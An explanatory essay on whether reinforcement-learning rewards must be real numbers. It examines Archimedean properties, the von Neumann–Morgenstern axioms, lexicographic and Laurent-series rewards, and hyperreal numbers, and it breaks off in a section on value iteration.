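# Must reinforcement-learning rewards be real numbers? Hyperreal, surreal, ordinal and lexicographic alternatives

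## Rewards, expected values and the Archimedean property

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical score called the reward. The reward is almost always a real number, such as 1 for winning a game of chess and −1 for losing it, or −1 for every step a robot spends inside a maze. Real numbers have the Archimedean property, so they cannot represent one outcome as infinitely better or worse than another. Samuel Allen Alexander argued in 2020 that reinforcement learning with real-valued rewards will therefore probably not lead to general intelligence, and various researchers have proposed other kinds of reward. Whether these are needed depends on what rewards are for and what we require of rational preferences.

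### The reinforcement-learning loop

The learner, or agent, interacts with its environment, which is everything outside the agent, in a series of steps. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment then returns a reward and a new observation. A policy is a rule that fixes which action the agent takes in each situation, or the probability of each action. The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions and, for every state and action, a probability for each possible next state and reward. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that affects what happens next.

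What the agent tries to make large is the return, the accumulated reward over its run. Later rewards often count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the reward after the first action, R₂ the reward after the second, and so on.

A robot at a fork can go left for a reward of 2, which ends the run, or right for rewards of 0, 0 and then 3. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the return on the right is 0.81 × 3 = 2.43, so right is better. With γ = 0.5 it is 0.75, so left is better. If γ is 0.9 but there is a one-in-five chance that a locked door on the right leaves the robot with nothing, the expected return on the right, which is the average over the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is 0.8 × 2.43, or about 1.94. Left is then slightly better.

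The example involves adding rewards, multiplying them by a probability or a discount factor, and comparing the results. Any substitute for real-valued reward must support these operations or work without them.

Discounting also makes endless runs easier to compare. Without it, a reward of 1 at every step and a reward of 2 at every step both add up to infinity. With γ = 0.9, they add up to 10 and 20. The infinite totals come from the length of the run, since each reward is finite. The dispute over real numbers is instead about whether a single reward can be infinitely larger than another.

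Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004. It holds that every goal or purpose can be understood as maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", the reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets this beside the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are right, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build artificial intelligence. If some goal can't be expressed as a reward, it might not be enough. Sutton specifies a scalar, meaning a single quantity, which need not be a real number. Bowling and colleagues take it to be real, as almost everyone does.

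### Infinite and infinitesimal amounts

For any positive real numbers x and y, however small x is and however large y is, some whole number n makes n times x greater than y. This is the Archimedean property. For example, a reward of 0.001 collected a billion and one times adds up to more than a single reward of a million.

If no n is large enough, then y is infinite relative to x, and x is infinitesimal relative to y. Used alone, "infinitesimal" means a quantity greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. One divided by an infinitesimal is an infinite number, so a number system that permits division contains both kinds or neither. Systems that contain them are non-Archimedean.

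The real numbers contain neither. Suppose that some positive real numbers were infinitesimal. They would all lie below 1, so they would have a least upper bound c, because every non-empty set of real numbers with an upper bound has a least one. If c were infinitesimal, 2c would be a larger infinitesimal, so c would not be an upper bound. If c were not infinitesimal, c/2 would not be either, so c/2 would be a smaller upper bound than c. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no positive real number is infinitesimal.

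Simply adding ∞ to the real numbers does not help much either. Since ∞ + 1 and half of ∞ both equal ∞, an agent with such rewards would value a fifty-fifty chance of an infinite prize as highly as the prize itself. Proposals for richer rewards therefore need systems in which infinite amounts differ in size and obey something like ordinary arithmetic.

Real-valued rewards still satisfy the Archimedean property when they are discounted. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step never adds up to more than 10, so an agent prefers a certain prize of 11 however long the stream of rewards lasts. But the prize is only eleven times the size of one reward, and the agent will choose the endless stream instead if the chance of winning the prize is below 10/11. In decisions under risk, real-valued rewards always allow this kind of trade-off between the size of a reward and its probability.

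### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Decision theorists study such exchanges through lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a policy in an uncertain environment amounts to a lottery over the ways a run might go. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern identified four axioms that an agent's preferences must satisfy if it is to rank lotteries by expected utility, where the utility of each outcome is a single real number.

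Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Being indifferent means being equally happy with either, so an agent that simply cannot compare two lotteries violates completeness. Whether rationality requires completeness is contentious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of choosing between making two more people literate and letting two more people live to sixty, and many philosophers deny that a rational person must be able to rank these options.

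Transitivity means that an agent who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also finds A at least as good as C. The standard defence is the money-pump argument. An agent who starts with A, likes B at least as much as A and C at least as much as B, but strictly prefers A to C, can swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay a small sum to get A back. The agent then has A again but less money, and the cycle can repeat.

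Independence is less obvious. Bowling and colleagues explain it with two coins that have the same probability of heads. The first gives an apple on heads and the second gives a banana, while both give chocolate on tails. An agent who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the first coin, whatever the probability of heads, because the chocolate is common to both.

Most of the dispute is about the continuity axiom. Under this axiom, if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some chance mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. For example, if the agent prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, there must be some weighted coin that makes it indifferent between getting the banana for certain and flipping the coin for the apple or the chocolate.

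Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if they rank lotteries by the expected value of a real-valued utility. That is, there is a function u from lotteries to real numbers such that the agent finds A at least as good as B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B), and the utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Only the zero point and the unit of u are arbitrary, as with temperature scales.

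Continuity also makes the measurement possible. In the encyclopedia's example, someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is assigned 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must be assigned 3/4, and if they are assigned 1 and 5, Bangkok must be assigned 4. Without a break-even chance, there would be no number to assign to Bangkok.

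Utilities can, in principle, be converted into rewards easily. Bowling and colleagues point out that the reward for each step can be defined as the resulting change in utility, so that the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. Such a reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, but their theorem adds a fifth axiom under which it need only depend on the latest step.

### An infinitely bad outcome

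An agent can take a safe outcome worth 10, or try for one worth 11 with a probability ε of ending in a disaster worth −M instead. Its expected utility from trying is 11(1 − ε) − Mε, which exceeds 10 whenever ε is below 1/(M + 11). The agent therefore accepts a risk of nearly one in a million if M is a million, and nearly one in a trillion if M is a trillion. Raising M shrinks the acceptable risk, but no real number M reduces it to zero.

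*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies an agent that accepts no risk of disaster. The paper assumes a critically unsafe outcome so bad that any lottery that includes it with positive probability is worse than every lottery over safe outcomes. These preferences violate continuity. Suppose the agent prefers safe outcome p to safe outcome q, and is offered a lottery that gives p with probability α and the disaster otherwise. The lottery is worse than q for every α below 1, but at α = 1 it is just p, which is better than q. No α makes the agent indifferent between the lottery and q, so no real-valued utility can represent these preferences by its expected value.

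Such preferences are not clearly irrational. The forum post *VNM expected utility theory* gives an example that makes continuity, also called the Archimedean axiom, look harsh. Under the axiom, if you prefer green socks to red ones, you must be willing to give up some small probability of immortality to get the green. The post does not treat this as a requirement of rationality, though it finds the axiom less limiting than it looks. People do cross a busy road to pick up a dropped banknote, accepting a tiny risk of death for a tiny gain, but this behaviour does not show that someone who stayed on the pavement would be making a mistake.

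Dropping continuity while keeping the other three axioms creates a difficulty for finite sequences of outcomes that run from very good to catastrophic, each a little worse than the one before. If continuity holds for every three neighbouring outcomes, each gap in value is a finite multiple of the next. Multiplying these ratios shows that every gap is a finite multiple of every other, so no drop is infinitely larger than another. Anyone who believes that the catastrophic outcome is infinitely bad must therefore accept that two neighbouring gaps somewhere in the sequence differ infinitely in size. A defender can reply that some sequences do contain such a point, for instance where injury turns into death, but in a finely graded sequence it may be hard to say where that point is.

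### Lexicographic order

Lexicographic order can describe an agent that puts safety before everything else. Each option gets a list of numbers instead of one, and the lists are compared like words in a dictionary, by the first entry, then by the second only if the first entries are equal, and so on. If the first entry is the probability of staying safe and the second is the expected reward, then (0.991, 3) beats (0.990, 500), and (0.991, 500) beats (0.991, 3). The order is non-Archimedean because (0, 1) added to itself any number of times never exceeds (1, 0).

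For a finite set of options, the lists can always be replaced by real numbers that preserve their order. With a continuum of options, this can be impossible. Suppose a real-valued function ranked all pairs (x, y), with both entries between 0 and 1, in lexicographic order. For every x, its value at (x, 0) would be less than its value at (x, 1), and the gap between those values would contain a fraction. The gaps for different x would not overlap, so each x would need a different fraction, but there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions.

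### Two senses of "ordinal"

The word "ordinal" has two unrelated meanings in this subject. One is the transfinite ordinal, a number that continues counting past the finite ones. Omega (ω) comes after 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω + ω. No finite sum of ones reaches ω, so a reward of ω would be infinitely larger than a reward of 1.

An ordinal-scale reward, by contrast, records only which outcome ranks higher, not how much higher, and involves nothing infinite. Averages of such rewards are not meaningful, because they depend on which numbers represent the ranks. In the encyclopedia's illustration, one pair of outcomes has ranks 2 and 4 and another has ranks 0 and 5. With even chances, the first pair averages 3 and the second 2.5. Replacing 5 with 10 preserves the order but raises the second pair's average to 5, above the first. An agent with only ranks therefore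 cannot maximise an expected return in the ordinary way.

### Four views of reward

Alexander and others would keep a single quantity for each reward but draw it from a number system with infinite or infinitesimal members, such as the hyperreals or the surreals. Shakerinava and colleagues prefer prioritised vectors, which are lists of real numbers in lexicographic order. They build on a theorem that Melvin Hausner proved in 1954, which shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, but not necessarily continuity, maximises expected utility with such lists as its utilities. A third group works from rankings or preferences, which require judgements about which of two outcomes is better but not by how much. Others hold that real numbers are enough. They can accept continuity as a reasonable demand on goals, or argue that a large enough finite reward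 serves the same purpose as an infinite one.

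## The argument that some tasks need more than real-valued rewards

Some collections contain an endless chain of items, each clearly better than the one before, and another item clearly better than every item in the chain. *The Archimedean trap* (Alexander, 2020) proves that real-valued scores cannot keep all of these steps above a fixed minimum size. Alexander concludes that real-valued rewards mislead an agent whose task has this structure. The proof is short and correct, but its consequences for rewards are less clear. An agent choosing between outcomes that are certain needs only their ranking, which real numbers can usually preserve.

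### Differences of at least a fixed size

The usual Archimedean property involves adding a number to itself n times. Songs and mathematical theories can't be added this way, so Alexander restates the property using only comparisons. He fixes a positive real number r and calls one number significantly less than another if it is smaller by at least r. With r = 1, for example, 3 is significantly less than 4 but not significantly less than 3.9.

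If each number in an infinite sequence of real numbers x₀, x₁, x₂, … is significantly less than the next, then every real number y is significantly less than some member of the sequence. This is Alexander's generalised Archimedean property. For example, if r = 1, x₀ = 0 and y = 100, then x₁₀₁ or an earlier member is large enough, because 101 steps of at least 1 lead to at least 101.

To prove this, suppose the property fails for some y. Then every member of the sequence is below y + r, so the sequence has a least upper bound z. The smaller number z − r is not an upper bound, so some xᵢ is greater than z − r. The next member is larger than xᵢ by at least r, so it is greater than z, which contradicts z being an upper bound. The usual property also gives a quicker proof. After n steps the sequence has risen by at least n times r, which exceeds any given number once n is large enough.

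The restated property makes sense for things that are not numbers. Alexander considers any collection with a relation ≪, read as "significantly less than". The collection is Archimedean if, for every endless chain x₀ ≪ x₁ ≪ x₂ ≪ … and every item y, there is some i with y ≪ xᵢ. A function f that gives each item a real number accurately measures the collection if, for some positive r and all items a and b,

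a ≪ b exactly when f(a) ≤ f(b) − r.

The size of r is unimportant, since multiplying every score by ten also multiplies r by ten, but the same r must apply to every pair.

His main result is that no real-valued function accurately measures a non-Archimedean collection. Suppose some function f did. The collection contains an endless chain x₁ ≪ x₂ ≪ … and an item y such that y ≪ xᵢ does not hold for any i. By accuracy, each score in the chain is at least r above the previous one. Since the real numbers have the generalised property, f(y) ≤ f(xᵢ) − r for some i. By accuracy again, y ≪ xᵢ, which contradicts the choice of y.

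Utility theorists had already met this obstacle in their work on semiorders, which model people who notice a difference only when it is large enough. Someone may not taste one extra grain of sugar in a coffee, for example, but will taste a spoonful. The natural scores for such a person have a constant threshold, so that one option is better than another only if its score is more than 1 higher. Bosi, Estevan and Zuanon (2024), in *Partial representations of orderings*, say it is well known that such scores rule out two patterns, an endless rising chain with something above all of it and an endless falling chain with something below all of it. Estevan (2020), in *A Debreu's Open Gap Lemma for semiorders*, cites a theorem that, for what he calls typical semiorders, such scores exist exactly when neither pattern occurs and the order meets a technical separability condition. Alexander's contribution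 therefore lies more in applying this obstacle to rewards than in identifying it.

### A chain of mathematical theories

Alexander's most rigorous example comes from logic. Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A theory is consistent if no contradiction follows from its axioms, and logicians can write a sentence of arithmetic, Con(T), expressing that the theory T is consistent. Kurt Gödel proved that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, does not prove its own consistency. The same holds for any consistent theory that extends it with axioms a program could list.

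Let x₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let each xᵢ₊₁ be xᵢ with Con(xᵢ) as an extra axiom. All these axioms are true, so all the theories are consistent. Let U be the theory that contains the axioms of every xᵢ, and let y be Peano arithmetic with Con(U) as an extra axiom. One theory counts as significantly weaker than another if the other proves its consistency.

Each xᵢ is then significantly weaker than xᵢ₊₁, which has Con(xᵢ) as an axiom. Each xᵢ is also significantly weaker than y. Any contradiction that followed from xᵢ would also follow from U, so a theory that proves U consistent also proves xᵢ consistent.

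We still need to check that y is never significantly weaker than some xᵢ. Suppose xᵢ proved Con(y). If xᵢ were inconsistent, there would be a finite derivation of a contradiction from its axioms. Peano arithmetic can verify any such derivation, so y would prove that xᵢ is inconsistent. But y also proves that xᵢ is consistent, so y would be inconsistent, contrary to Con(y). The theory xᵢ can carry out this reasoning, so it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

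The collection is therefore non-Archimedean, and any attempt to score it accurately fails. If r = 1 and x₀ scores 0, each xᵢ must score at least i. If y scores 1,000, then x₁₀₀₀ must score at least 1,000 because of its place in the chain, but at most 999 because it is significantly weaker than y. A higher score for y leads to the same conflict later in the chain.

To turn this into a task, Alexander imagines an agent that types up a theory and takes an action called "stand and bow" when it has finished. It then receives applause according to the theory's strength, or tomatoes if the theory is inconsistent. No algorithm can judge the strength of every theory, so Alexander requires each theory to come with a proof of its consistency in ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that every xᵢ and y are consistent. A program can check these proofs, but it still cannot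 compare the strength of every pair of theories. The environment could avoid this problem by accepting only the theories xᵢ and y, whose order is already clear.

Alexander also expects the complaint that the task is contrived, and replies that contrived cases are normal in impossibility proofs. For example, the proof that no program can decide whether any given program will halt relies on programs that nobody would otherwise write. This is a fair defence of the claim that some conceivable tasks have a non-Archimedean structure, though it doesn't show that such tasks are common or important.

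### Running times and a surgeon

The running times of algorithms form a similar chain. Let xᵢ be an algorithm whose running time on an input of size n is proportional to nⁱ, and let y be one whose running time is proportional to 2ⁿ. As n grows, each power of n eventually exceeds the previous one by any given factor, and 2ⁿ outgrows them all, though this can take a while. At n = 100, 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which is more than n¹⁵ but less than n¹⁶, and it overtakes n¹⁶ before n reaches 110. The running times on any single input are all finite numbers, so the non-Archimedean order appears only when we compare growth over all input sizes.

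Alexander offers other cases more tentatively, such as the beauty of music and John Stuart Mill's higher pleasures. His medical example comes from *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017), which lists infinite rewards among four main difficulties in designing rewards. In planning cancer treatment, according to the survey, the death of a patient "should be avoided at any cost". An infinitely negative reward breaks classic reinforcement-learning algorithms, so the designer has to choose an arbitrary finite penalty.

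To fit this case to his result, Alexander adds a robotic surgeon with an endless list of bad procedures, each significantly worse than the one before but all significantly better than killing the patient. This chain runs downwards, but his definition covers only rising chains. A collection of just these procedures and the patient's death has no endless rising chain, so it counts as Archimedean and his result does not apply to it. Reversing the order and flipping the sign of every score fixes this by turning the falling chain into a rising one, and the same proof then works. The condition that Bosi and colleagues state already covers both directions.

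It is less clear why a surgeon's options should include an endless list of ever worse procedures. The original example doesn't need one. If the possible outcomes are a cure, survival with side effects, and death, then scores of 2, 1 and 0 measure them accurately with r = 1. The problem with a finite penalty here is how much risk of death the agent will accept, which Alexander's result does not address.

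### Scores that keep the ranking

Scores may put everything in the right order even where no accurate scores exist. In the chain of theories, give each xᵢ a score of 1 − 2⁻ⁱ and give y a score of 1. The scores in the chain are then 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, always below 1. Every theory outscores all the weaker ones, but not by a fixed margin, because each gap is half the one before. An agent that can have any of the theories for certain and picks the one with the highest score will correctly pick y. For choices of this kind, Alexander overstates his case when he writes that real-valued rewards must mislead the agent.

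He does recognise that such scores exist, but points out that they must level off. An increasing sequence that stays below the score of y converges to a limit, so the gaps between successive scores shrink towards zero whatever scores we choose. This causes problems in practice because a computer using the usual 64-bit number format rounds 1 − 2⁻⁵⁴ to exactly 1, so from x₅₄ onwards the chain has the same score as y.

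Learning from noisy rewards also becomes slow. The number of samples an agent needs to tell two averages apart grows with the inverse square of the gap between them. The gap between x₁₀ and x₁₁ is 1,024 times smaller than the gap between x₀ and x₁, so the agent needs about a million times as many samples. Scores of 1 − 1/(i + 1) level off more slowly, which reduces the factor to roughly 4,400, but no choice of scores avoids the problem.

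The ranking survives because any countable order fits into the fractions, a result that goes back to Georg Cantor. A collection is countable if its members can be put in a single list, even an endless one. The first item on the list can be given any fraction. Each later item belongs above all the items already placed, below all of them, or between two neighbours. There is always a free fraction in the right place, because the fractions have no largest or smallest member and there is another fraction between any two. Equally good items can share a score. Every countable set of choices therefore has real-valued utilities that preserve its order, as *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (2014) notes.

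Anything an agent types on a finite keyboard, such as a theory, is a finite string of symbols, and the set of all such strings is countable. The set of songs that Alexander's imagined agent could play on a piano is also countable, if a song is a finite series of key presses. Real-valued scores can therefore reproduce any ranking of these theories or songs, as long as any two items are comparable.

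Uncountable collections cannot always be ranked by real-valued scores. According to a theorem by the economist Gerard Debreu, which the same paper states, such scores exist for an uncountable order if and only if it has a countable subset with an item between any two items outside the subset, one better than the other. The real numbers meet this condition because the fractions are countable and there is a fraction between any two real numbers.

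*Continuous Representations of Preferences by Means of Two Continuous Functions* (2024) notes that the lexicographically ordered square of pairs (a, b), whose order real numbers cannot represent, fails this test. A separating subset would need a pair between (a, 0.2) and (a, 0.8) for every a, and there are uncountably many values of a.

Such orders can arise from very few outcomes once chance is involved. Suppose the agent in the cancer example first minimises the probability of death and then, among treatments with equal risk, maximises the probability of a cure. Each lottery over cure, side effects and death has a probability of survival and a probability of cure, and the agent compares these pairs lexicographically. Every positive probability of survival allows a range of probabilities of cure, so the obstacle is the same as in the square. Real numbers can rank the three outcomes, but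 no real-valued function ranks all the lotteries over them as this agent does. If the probabilities can only be fractions, the lotteries are countable and Cantor's method supplies scores, but a lottery's score is not generally the average of its outcomes' scores.

### A small chance of the top item

The shrinking gaps can matter most when scores are averaged, as they are in reinforcement learning. With scores of 1 − 2⁻ⁱ for each xᵢ in the chain and 1 for the top item y, a lottery that gives y with a 1% chance and x₀ otherwise has an expected score of 0.01. The agent will therefore prefer a certain x₁₀, which scores about 0.999. If y is supposed to be infinitely better than everything in the chain, this choice is wrong, because even a small chance of y should beat any xᵢ. Raising y's score limits the mistake to smaller chances of y but doesn't eliminate it, just as a larger penalty for disaster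 reduces the risk an agent accepts without eliminating it.

Sums cause a similar problem. With the original scores, collecting x₁ three times gives a total of 1.5, more than the 1 for collecting y once. This matters in reinforcement learning because the agent maximises accumulated reward. Alexander's argument against large finite substitutes, which uses an example with a red and a blue button, also depends on repeated rewards.

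Using lists of numbers as rewards avoids both mistakes. Each xᵢ gets the pair (0, i), y gets the pair (1, 0), and expected pairs are compared in lexicographic order. The 1% chance of y is then worth (0.01, 0), which beats the (0, 10) of x₁₀. No number of lesser items adds up to y.

### Fixed margins and continuity

However, Alexander's definitions do not require an agent to prefer the 1% chance of y, because his relation ≪ compares only items, not lotteries. An agent may rank y above every xᵢ and still sensibly prefer x₁₀ to a 1% chance of y. If it scores each xᵢ as 1 − 2⁻ⁱ and y as 1, and maximises the expected score, it satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including continuity, even though no real-valued scores for its items can keep a fixed margin.

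In the cancer example, by contrast, scores of 2, 1 and 0 keep a fixed margin between the three outcomes, but an agent that accepts no extra risk of death for any improvement in the chance of a cure violates continuity. Continuity can therefore fail without an endless chain, and it need not fail when fixed margins are lost. Alexander proves that real-valued scores cannot keep fixed margins in a non-Archimedean collection, but not that an agent facing such a collection must violate continuity. Such a violation would stop real-valued expected utility from representing the agent's preferences.

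An extra premise would connect the two, namely that at every point in the chain, the agent is indifferent between xᵢ₊₁ for certain and a fifty-fifty chance of xᵢ or xᵢ₊₂. Any real-valued expected utility function would then have to space the items' utilities equally, so they would rise without limit and y could not have a higher utility than all of them. If the agent's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, they must therefore violate continuity. The same conclusion follows if the steps in utility are unequal, as long as they don't shrink towards zero.

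For the theories, this premise does not follow from logic. The theory x₆ proves the consistency of x₅, but that does not determine how large a risk of ending up with x₄ is worth taking for the chance of x₆. Anyone who uses the theories to argue against real-valued expected utility must add a claim about how an agent should gamble between them. The example from Wirth and colleagues already includes such a claim in the phrase "at any cost", and the surgeon's endless list of procedures adds nothing to it.

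## Laurent-series and hyperreal rewards

If an agent must put avoiding a patient's death above any finite gain, it needs a penalty that no such gain can offset. The simplest number system with such penalties adds an infinitesimal, ε, and its powers to the real numbers. The hyperreal numbers contain far more, but nobody can fully specify them. Both systems complicate learning, because an algorithm that eventually detects any real difference between two actions may never detect an infinitesimal one.

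### Arithmetic with one infinitesimal

A Laurent-series reward is a sum of real multiples of powers of ε, such as

5/ε² − 3/ε + 7 + 2ε + 4ε² + …

The sum may include infinitely many positive powers of ε but only finitely many negative ones. A real reward is a series with no powers of ε. Since ε is infinitesimal, 1/ε is larger than every real number, and 1/ε² is larger than every real multiple of 1/ε.

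To compare two series, we find the lowest power of ε at which their coefficients differ, and the series with the larger coefficient there is greater. In one of Alexander's examples, 999,999ε⁵ is less than 0.00001ε⁴ because its ε⁴ coefficient is 0.

Alexander leaves out the arithmetic, but a return requires it. Series add coefficient by coefficient and multiply like polynomials, so

(2/ε + 3)(1 − ε) = 2/ε + 1 − 3ε.

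Each coefficient of a product is a finite sum, because each series has only finitely many negative powers. Every series except 0 has a reciprocal, so we can also divide. For example, 1/(1 − ε) is 1 + ε + ε² + ….

In the cancer example, let a cure score 2, survival with side effects 1, and death −1/ε. If a treatment has probability d of death and c of a cure, its expected reward is −d/ε + 1 + c − d. A treatment with a 1% risk of death and a 90% chance of a cure has an expected reward of −0.01/ε + 1.89. One with a 0.9% risk of death and no chance of a cure has a greater expected reward, −0.009/ε + 0.991. Between treatments with the same risk of death, the agent picks the one more likely to cure. No real-valued expected utility can represent these preferences. Only two coefficients matter here, so a two-entry reward vector would work equally well.

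Discounting infinite penalties can make an agent prefer certain death later to a risk of death now. With γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 1/ε for death, certain death in seven steps has an expected discounted penalty of 0.9⁷/ε, or about 0.478/ε, while a fifty-fifty chance of death now has an expected penalty of 0.5/ε. No finite reward can reverse this preference. A designer who wants to minimise the probability of death, whenever it might occur, must leave the infinite part of the reward undiscounted.

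### Endless levels of infinity

Alexander accepts that Laurent series can handle the cancer example, but argues that they still contain too few infinite numbers for general intelligence. He repeats the argument against real numbers at a higher level.

He first extends the relation ≪, "significantly less than", to Laurent series. The leading term of a series is its non-zero term with the lowest power of ε. For positive series, x ≪ y if y's leading term has a lower power of ε than x's, or if the powers are equal and y's leading coefficient is larger by at least r. With r = 1, each term of the endless sequence ε, 2ε, 3ε, … is significantly less than the next, but every term is below 1, so the Laurent series are non-Archimedean.

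Alexander then defines a larger kind of step. He writes x ≪′ y if there is an infinite chain x ≪ x₁ ≪ x₂ ≪ … whose members are all significantly less than y. For example, 1 ≪′ 1/ε, because 1, 2, 3, … all lie below 1/ε. A collection is semi-Archimedean if, for every infinite chain x₀ ≪′ x₁ ≪′ x₂ ≪′ … and every item y, there is some i with y ≪ xᵢ.

He proves that the Laurent series are semi-Archimedean. In an endless chain of positive series, each significantly less than the next, the leading power of ε either stays the same or falls. If it stays the same, the leading coefficients rise by at least r each time and eventually pass any real number, so anything above the whole chain must have a lower leading power. A larger step, from the start of such a chain to something above all of it, therefore lowers the leading power by at least one, and enough of these steps take it below the leading power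 of any given y. A chain that starts among the negative series reaches zero or above after one larger step, so the same conclusion holds.

Mathematical theories are not semi-Archimedean. Let y₁ be the theory that sits above the first chain of theories. A new chain starts from y₁, and each later theory adds the axiom that the previous one is consistent. Let y₂ be Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that every theory in this new chain is consistent. Then y₁ ≪′ y₂, and repeating the construction gives y₃, y₄ and so on. Adding to Peano arithmetic the axiom that all of these theories together are consistent gives a theory significantly stronger than every one of them. Laurent-series scores cannot preserve all of these significant differences in strength, and Alexander concludes that reinforcement learning with such rewards would probably still not lead to general intelligence.

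This objection, like his objection to real numbers, concerns margins, not order. It applies only to tasks with infinitely many levels of importance and something more important than all of them. A task with a hundred strict levels needs only a hundred powers of ε, and the cancer example needs two.

### Hyperreal numbers from sequences

The hyperreal numbers have no such ceiling. We represent each hyperreal by an infinite sequence of real numbers, and we add and multiply these sequences entry by entry. This alone does not give a usable number system, because the sequences 0, 1, 0, 1, … and 1, 0, 1, 0, … have a product of zero although neither is zero, and neither is greater than the other at every position.

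Alexander and Pedersen (2024), in *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*, explain the solution as an election in which every position votes. Two sequences represent the same hyperreal if a majority of positions vote that their entries are equal, and one hyperreal is less than another if a majority vote that its entry is smaller. Counting cannot settle an election with infinitely many voters, so we need a rule that decides which sets of positions are majorities. The rule must satisfy five conditions:

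- The empty set is not a majority.
- Any set that contains a majority is a majority.
- For any set of positions, either the set or its complement is a majority.
- The positions that two majorities share also form a majority.
- No single position is a majority.

The positions shared by any two majorities must also form a majority, which ensures that the order is transitive. If f is smaller than g on one majority of positions and g is smaller than h on another, then f is smaller than h wherever the two majorities overlap, and the condition makes this overlap a majority. The condition is strange because ordinary majorities can violate it, since two groups that each contain 60% of voters may share only 20%.

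A collection of majorities that meets all five conditions is a free ultrafilter. The conditions imply that no finite set is a majority, so any set that leaves out only finitely many positions is a majority. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … exceeds any given real number at all but finitely many positions, so it represents an infinite hyperreal. Likewise, 1, 1/2, 1/3, … represents an infinitesimal. The product of the two is 1, 1, 1, …, which represents the number 1. The sequence 1, 4, 9, … represents a larger infinite hyperreal than 1, 2, 3, … does.

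For any infinite list of hyperreals, some hyperreal is greater than all of them. Each hyperreal on the list is represented by a sequence of real numbers, and the greater one can be built from these sequences. Its nth entry is one more than the largest nth entry among the first n sequences, so it exceeds the kth sequence from position k onwards. An infinite chain of larger steps therefore always has a hyperreal above it, so the hyperreals are not semi-Archimedean.

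### Why nobody can exhibit a free ultrafilter

Whether 0, 1, 0, 1, … equals 0 or 1 depends on whether the odd or the even positions form a majority under the ultrafilter. An ultrafilter must determine the majority consistently for every way of splitting the positions in two, and there are uncountably many such splits. The proof that free ultrafilters exist relies on the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain sets exist without describing them.

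Coin tosses show why a description is so hard to find. Toss a fair coin for every position and ask how likely it is that the positions with heads form a majority. Swapping heads and tails turns every majority into a minority, so the probability would have to be 1/2. However, changing finitely many tosses never affects whether the heads form a majority, and by a standard theorem, any event with this property has probability 0 or 1. The event "heads form a majority" therefore cannot have a probability. Every event built in countably many steps from conditions on single tosses does have one, so no such construction produces a free ultrafilter.

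A program can't settle some comparisons between hyperreal rewards, because they have no answer until someone chooses an ultrafilter, and nobody can write one down. Alexander thinks this severely limits, or even ruins, the practical use of hyperreal rewards, though he would still use them to prove general theorems about agents.

### What computers can calculate

A program can avoid these comparisons by using only a small part of the hyperreals. Benci, Cococcioni and Fiaschi (2022), in *Non-Standard Analysis Revisited*, start with one infinite number α, which corresponds to the sequence 1, 2, 3, …, and write η for 1/α. In their simplest encoding, a number consists of a leading power of α and a fixed number of real coefficients. Sums, products and quotients often need more coefficients, so the program drops the smallest terms. For instance, it might keep the first three terms of 1/(α + 1) =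 η − η² + η³ − …. These numbers are in effect Laurent series in η, truncated to a fixed length.

The program can also calculate functions such as cos(3η) and exp(1 − η) from their usual series. But it cannot calculate sin α, and the axioms do not determine whether α is even. When hyperreals are represented as sequences, α is even exactly when the even positions form a majority, so calculating whether α is even would determine part of the ultrafilter.

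Benci and colleagues test their encoding on standard problems in numerical algebra. In one, they find the largest eigenvalue of a 3-by-3 matrix, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector without turning it. The usual iterative method reached the correct value, α + 5 − 4η, in a few steps. Another test uses a Markov chain, which is like an MDP without actions or rewards. The process can enter one of its five states only from one other state, with probability η, and it leaves immediately. The program calculates that the process spends about 0.173η of its time there. The encoding can therefore represent an event that is possible but infinitely rare, which a small real probability only approximates.

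Rounding caused errors in other calculations. When the program inverted the 3-by-3 matrix, it returned an entry of about −1.3 × 10¹⁶ where the correct entry was about 0.031α. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is infinitely larger than the smallest, so the calculation can magnify rounding errors by an infinite factor. In a test on an 8-by-8 matrix, the program searched for the eigenvalue η + 2η² + 9η³. It found the first two coefficients immediately, but its estimates of the third varied between about 2.8 and 11.7 before it stopped at 8.444. A reinforcement-learning program that stored its rewards this way could have similar errors in its least important coefficients.

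### Learning an infinitesimal difference

Value iteration is a standard algorithm for finding the best policy in an MDP with known probabilities and rewards. It keeps an estimate of the best possible return from each state and updates all the estimates in repeated sweeps. For each action in a state, it adds the expected reward to γ times the expected estimate for the next state, and the largest total becomes the state's new estimate. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With real rewards, the errors eventually become smaller than any nonzero difference between the values of two actions.

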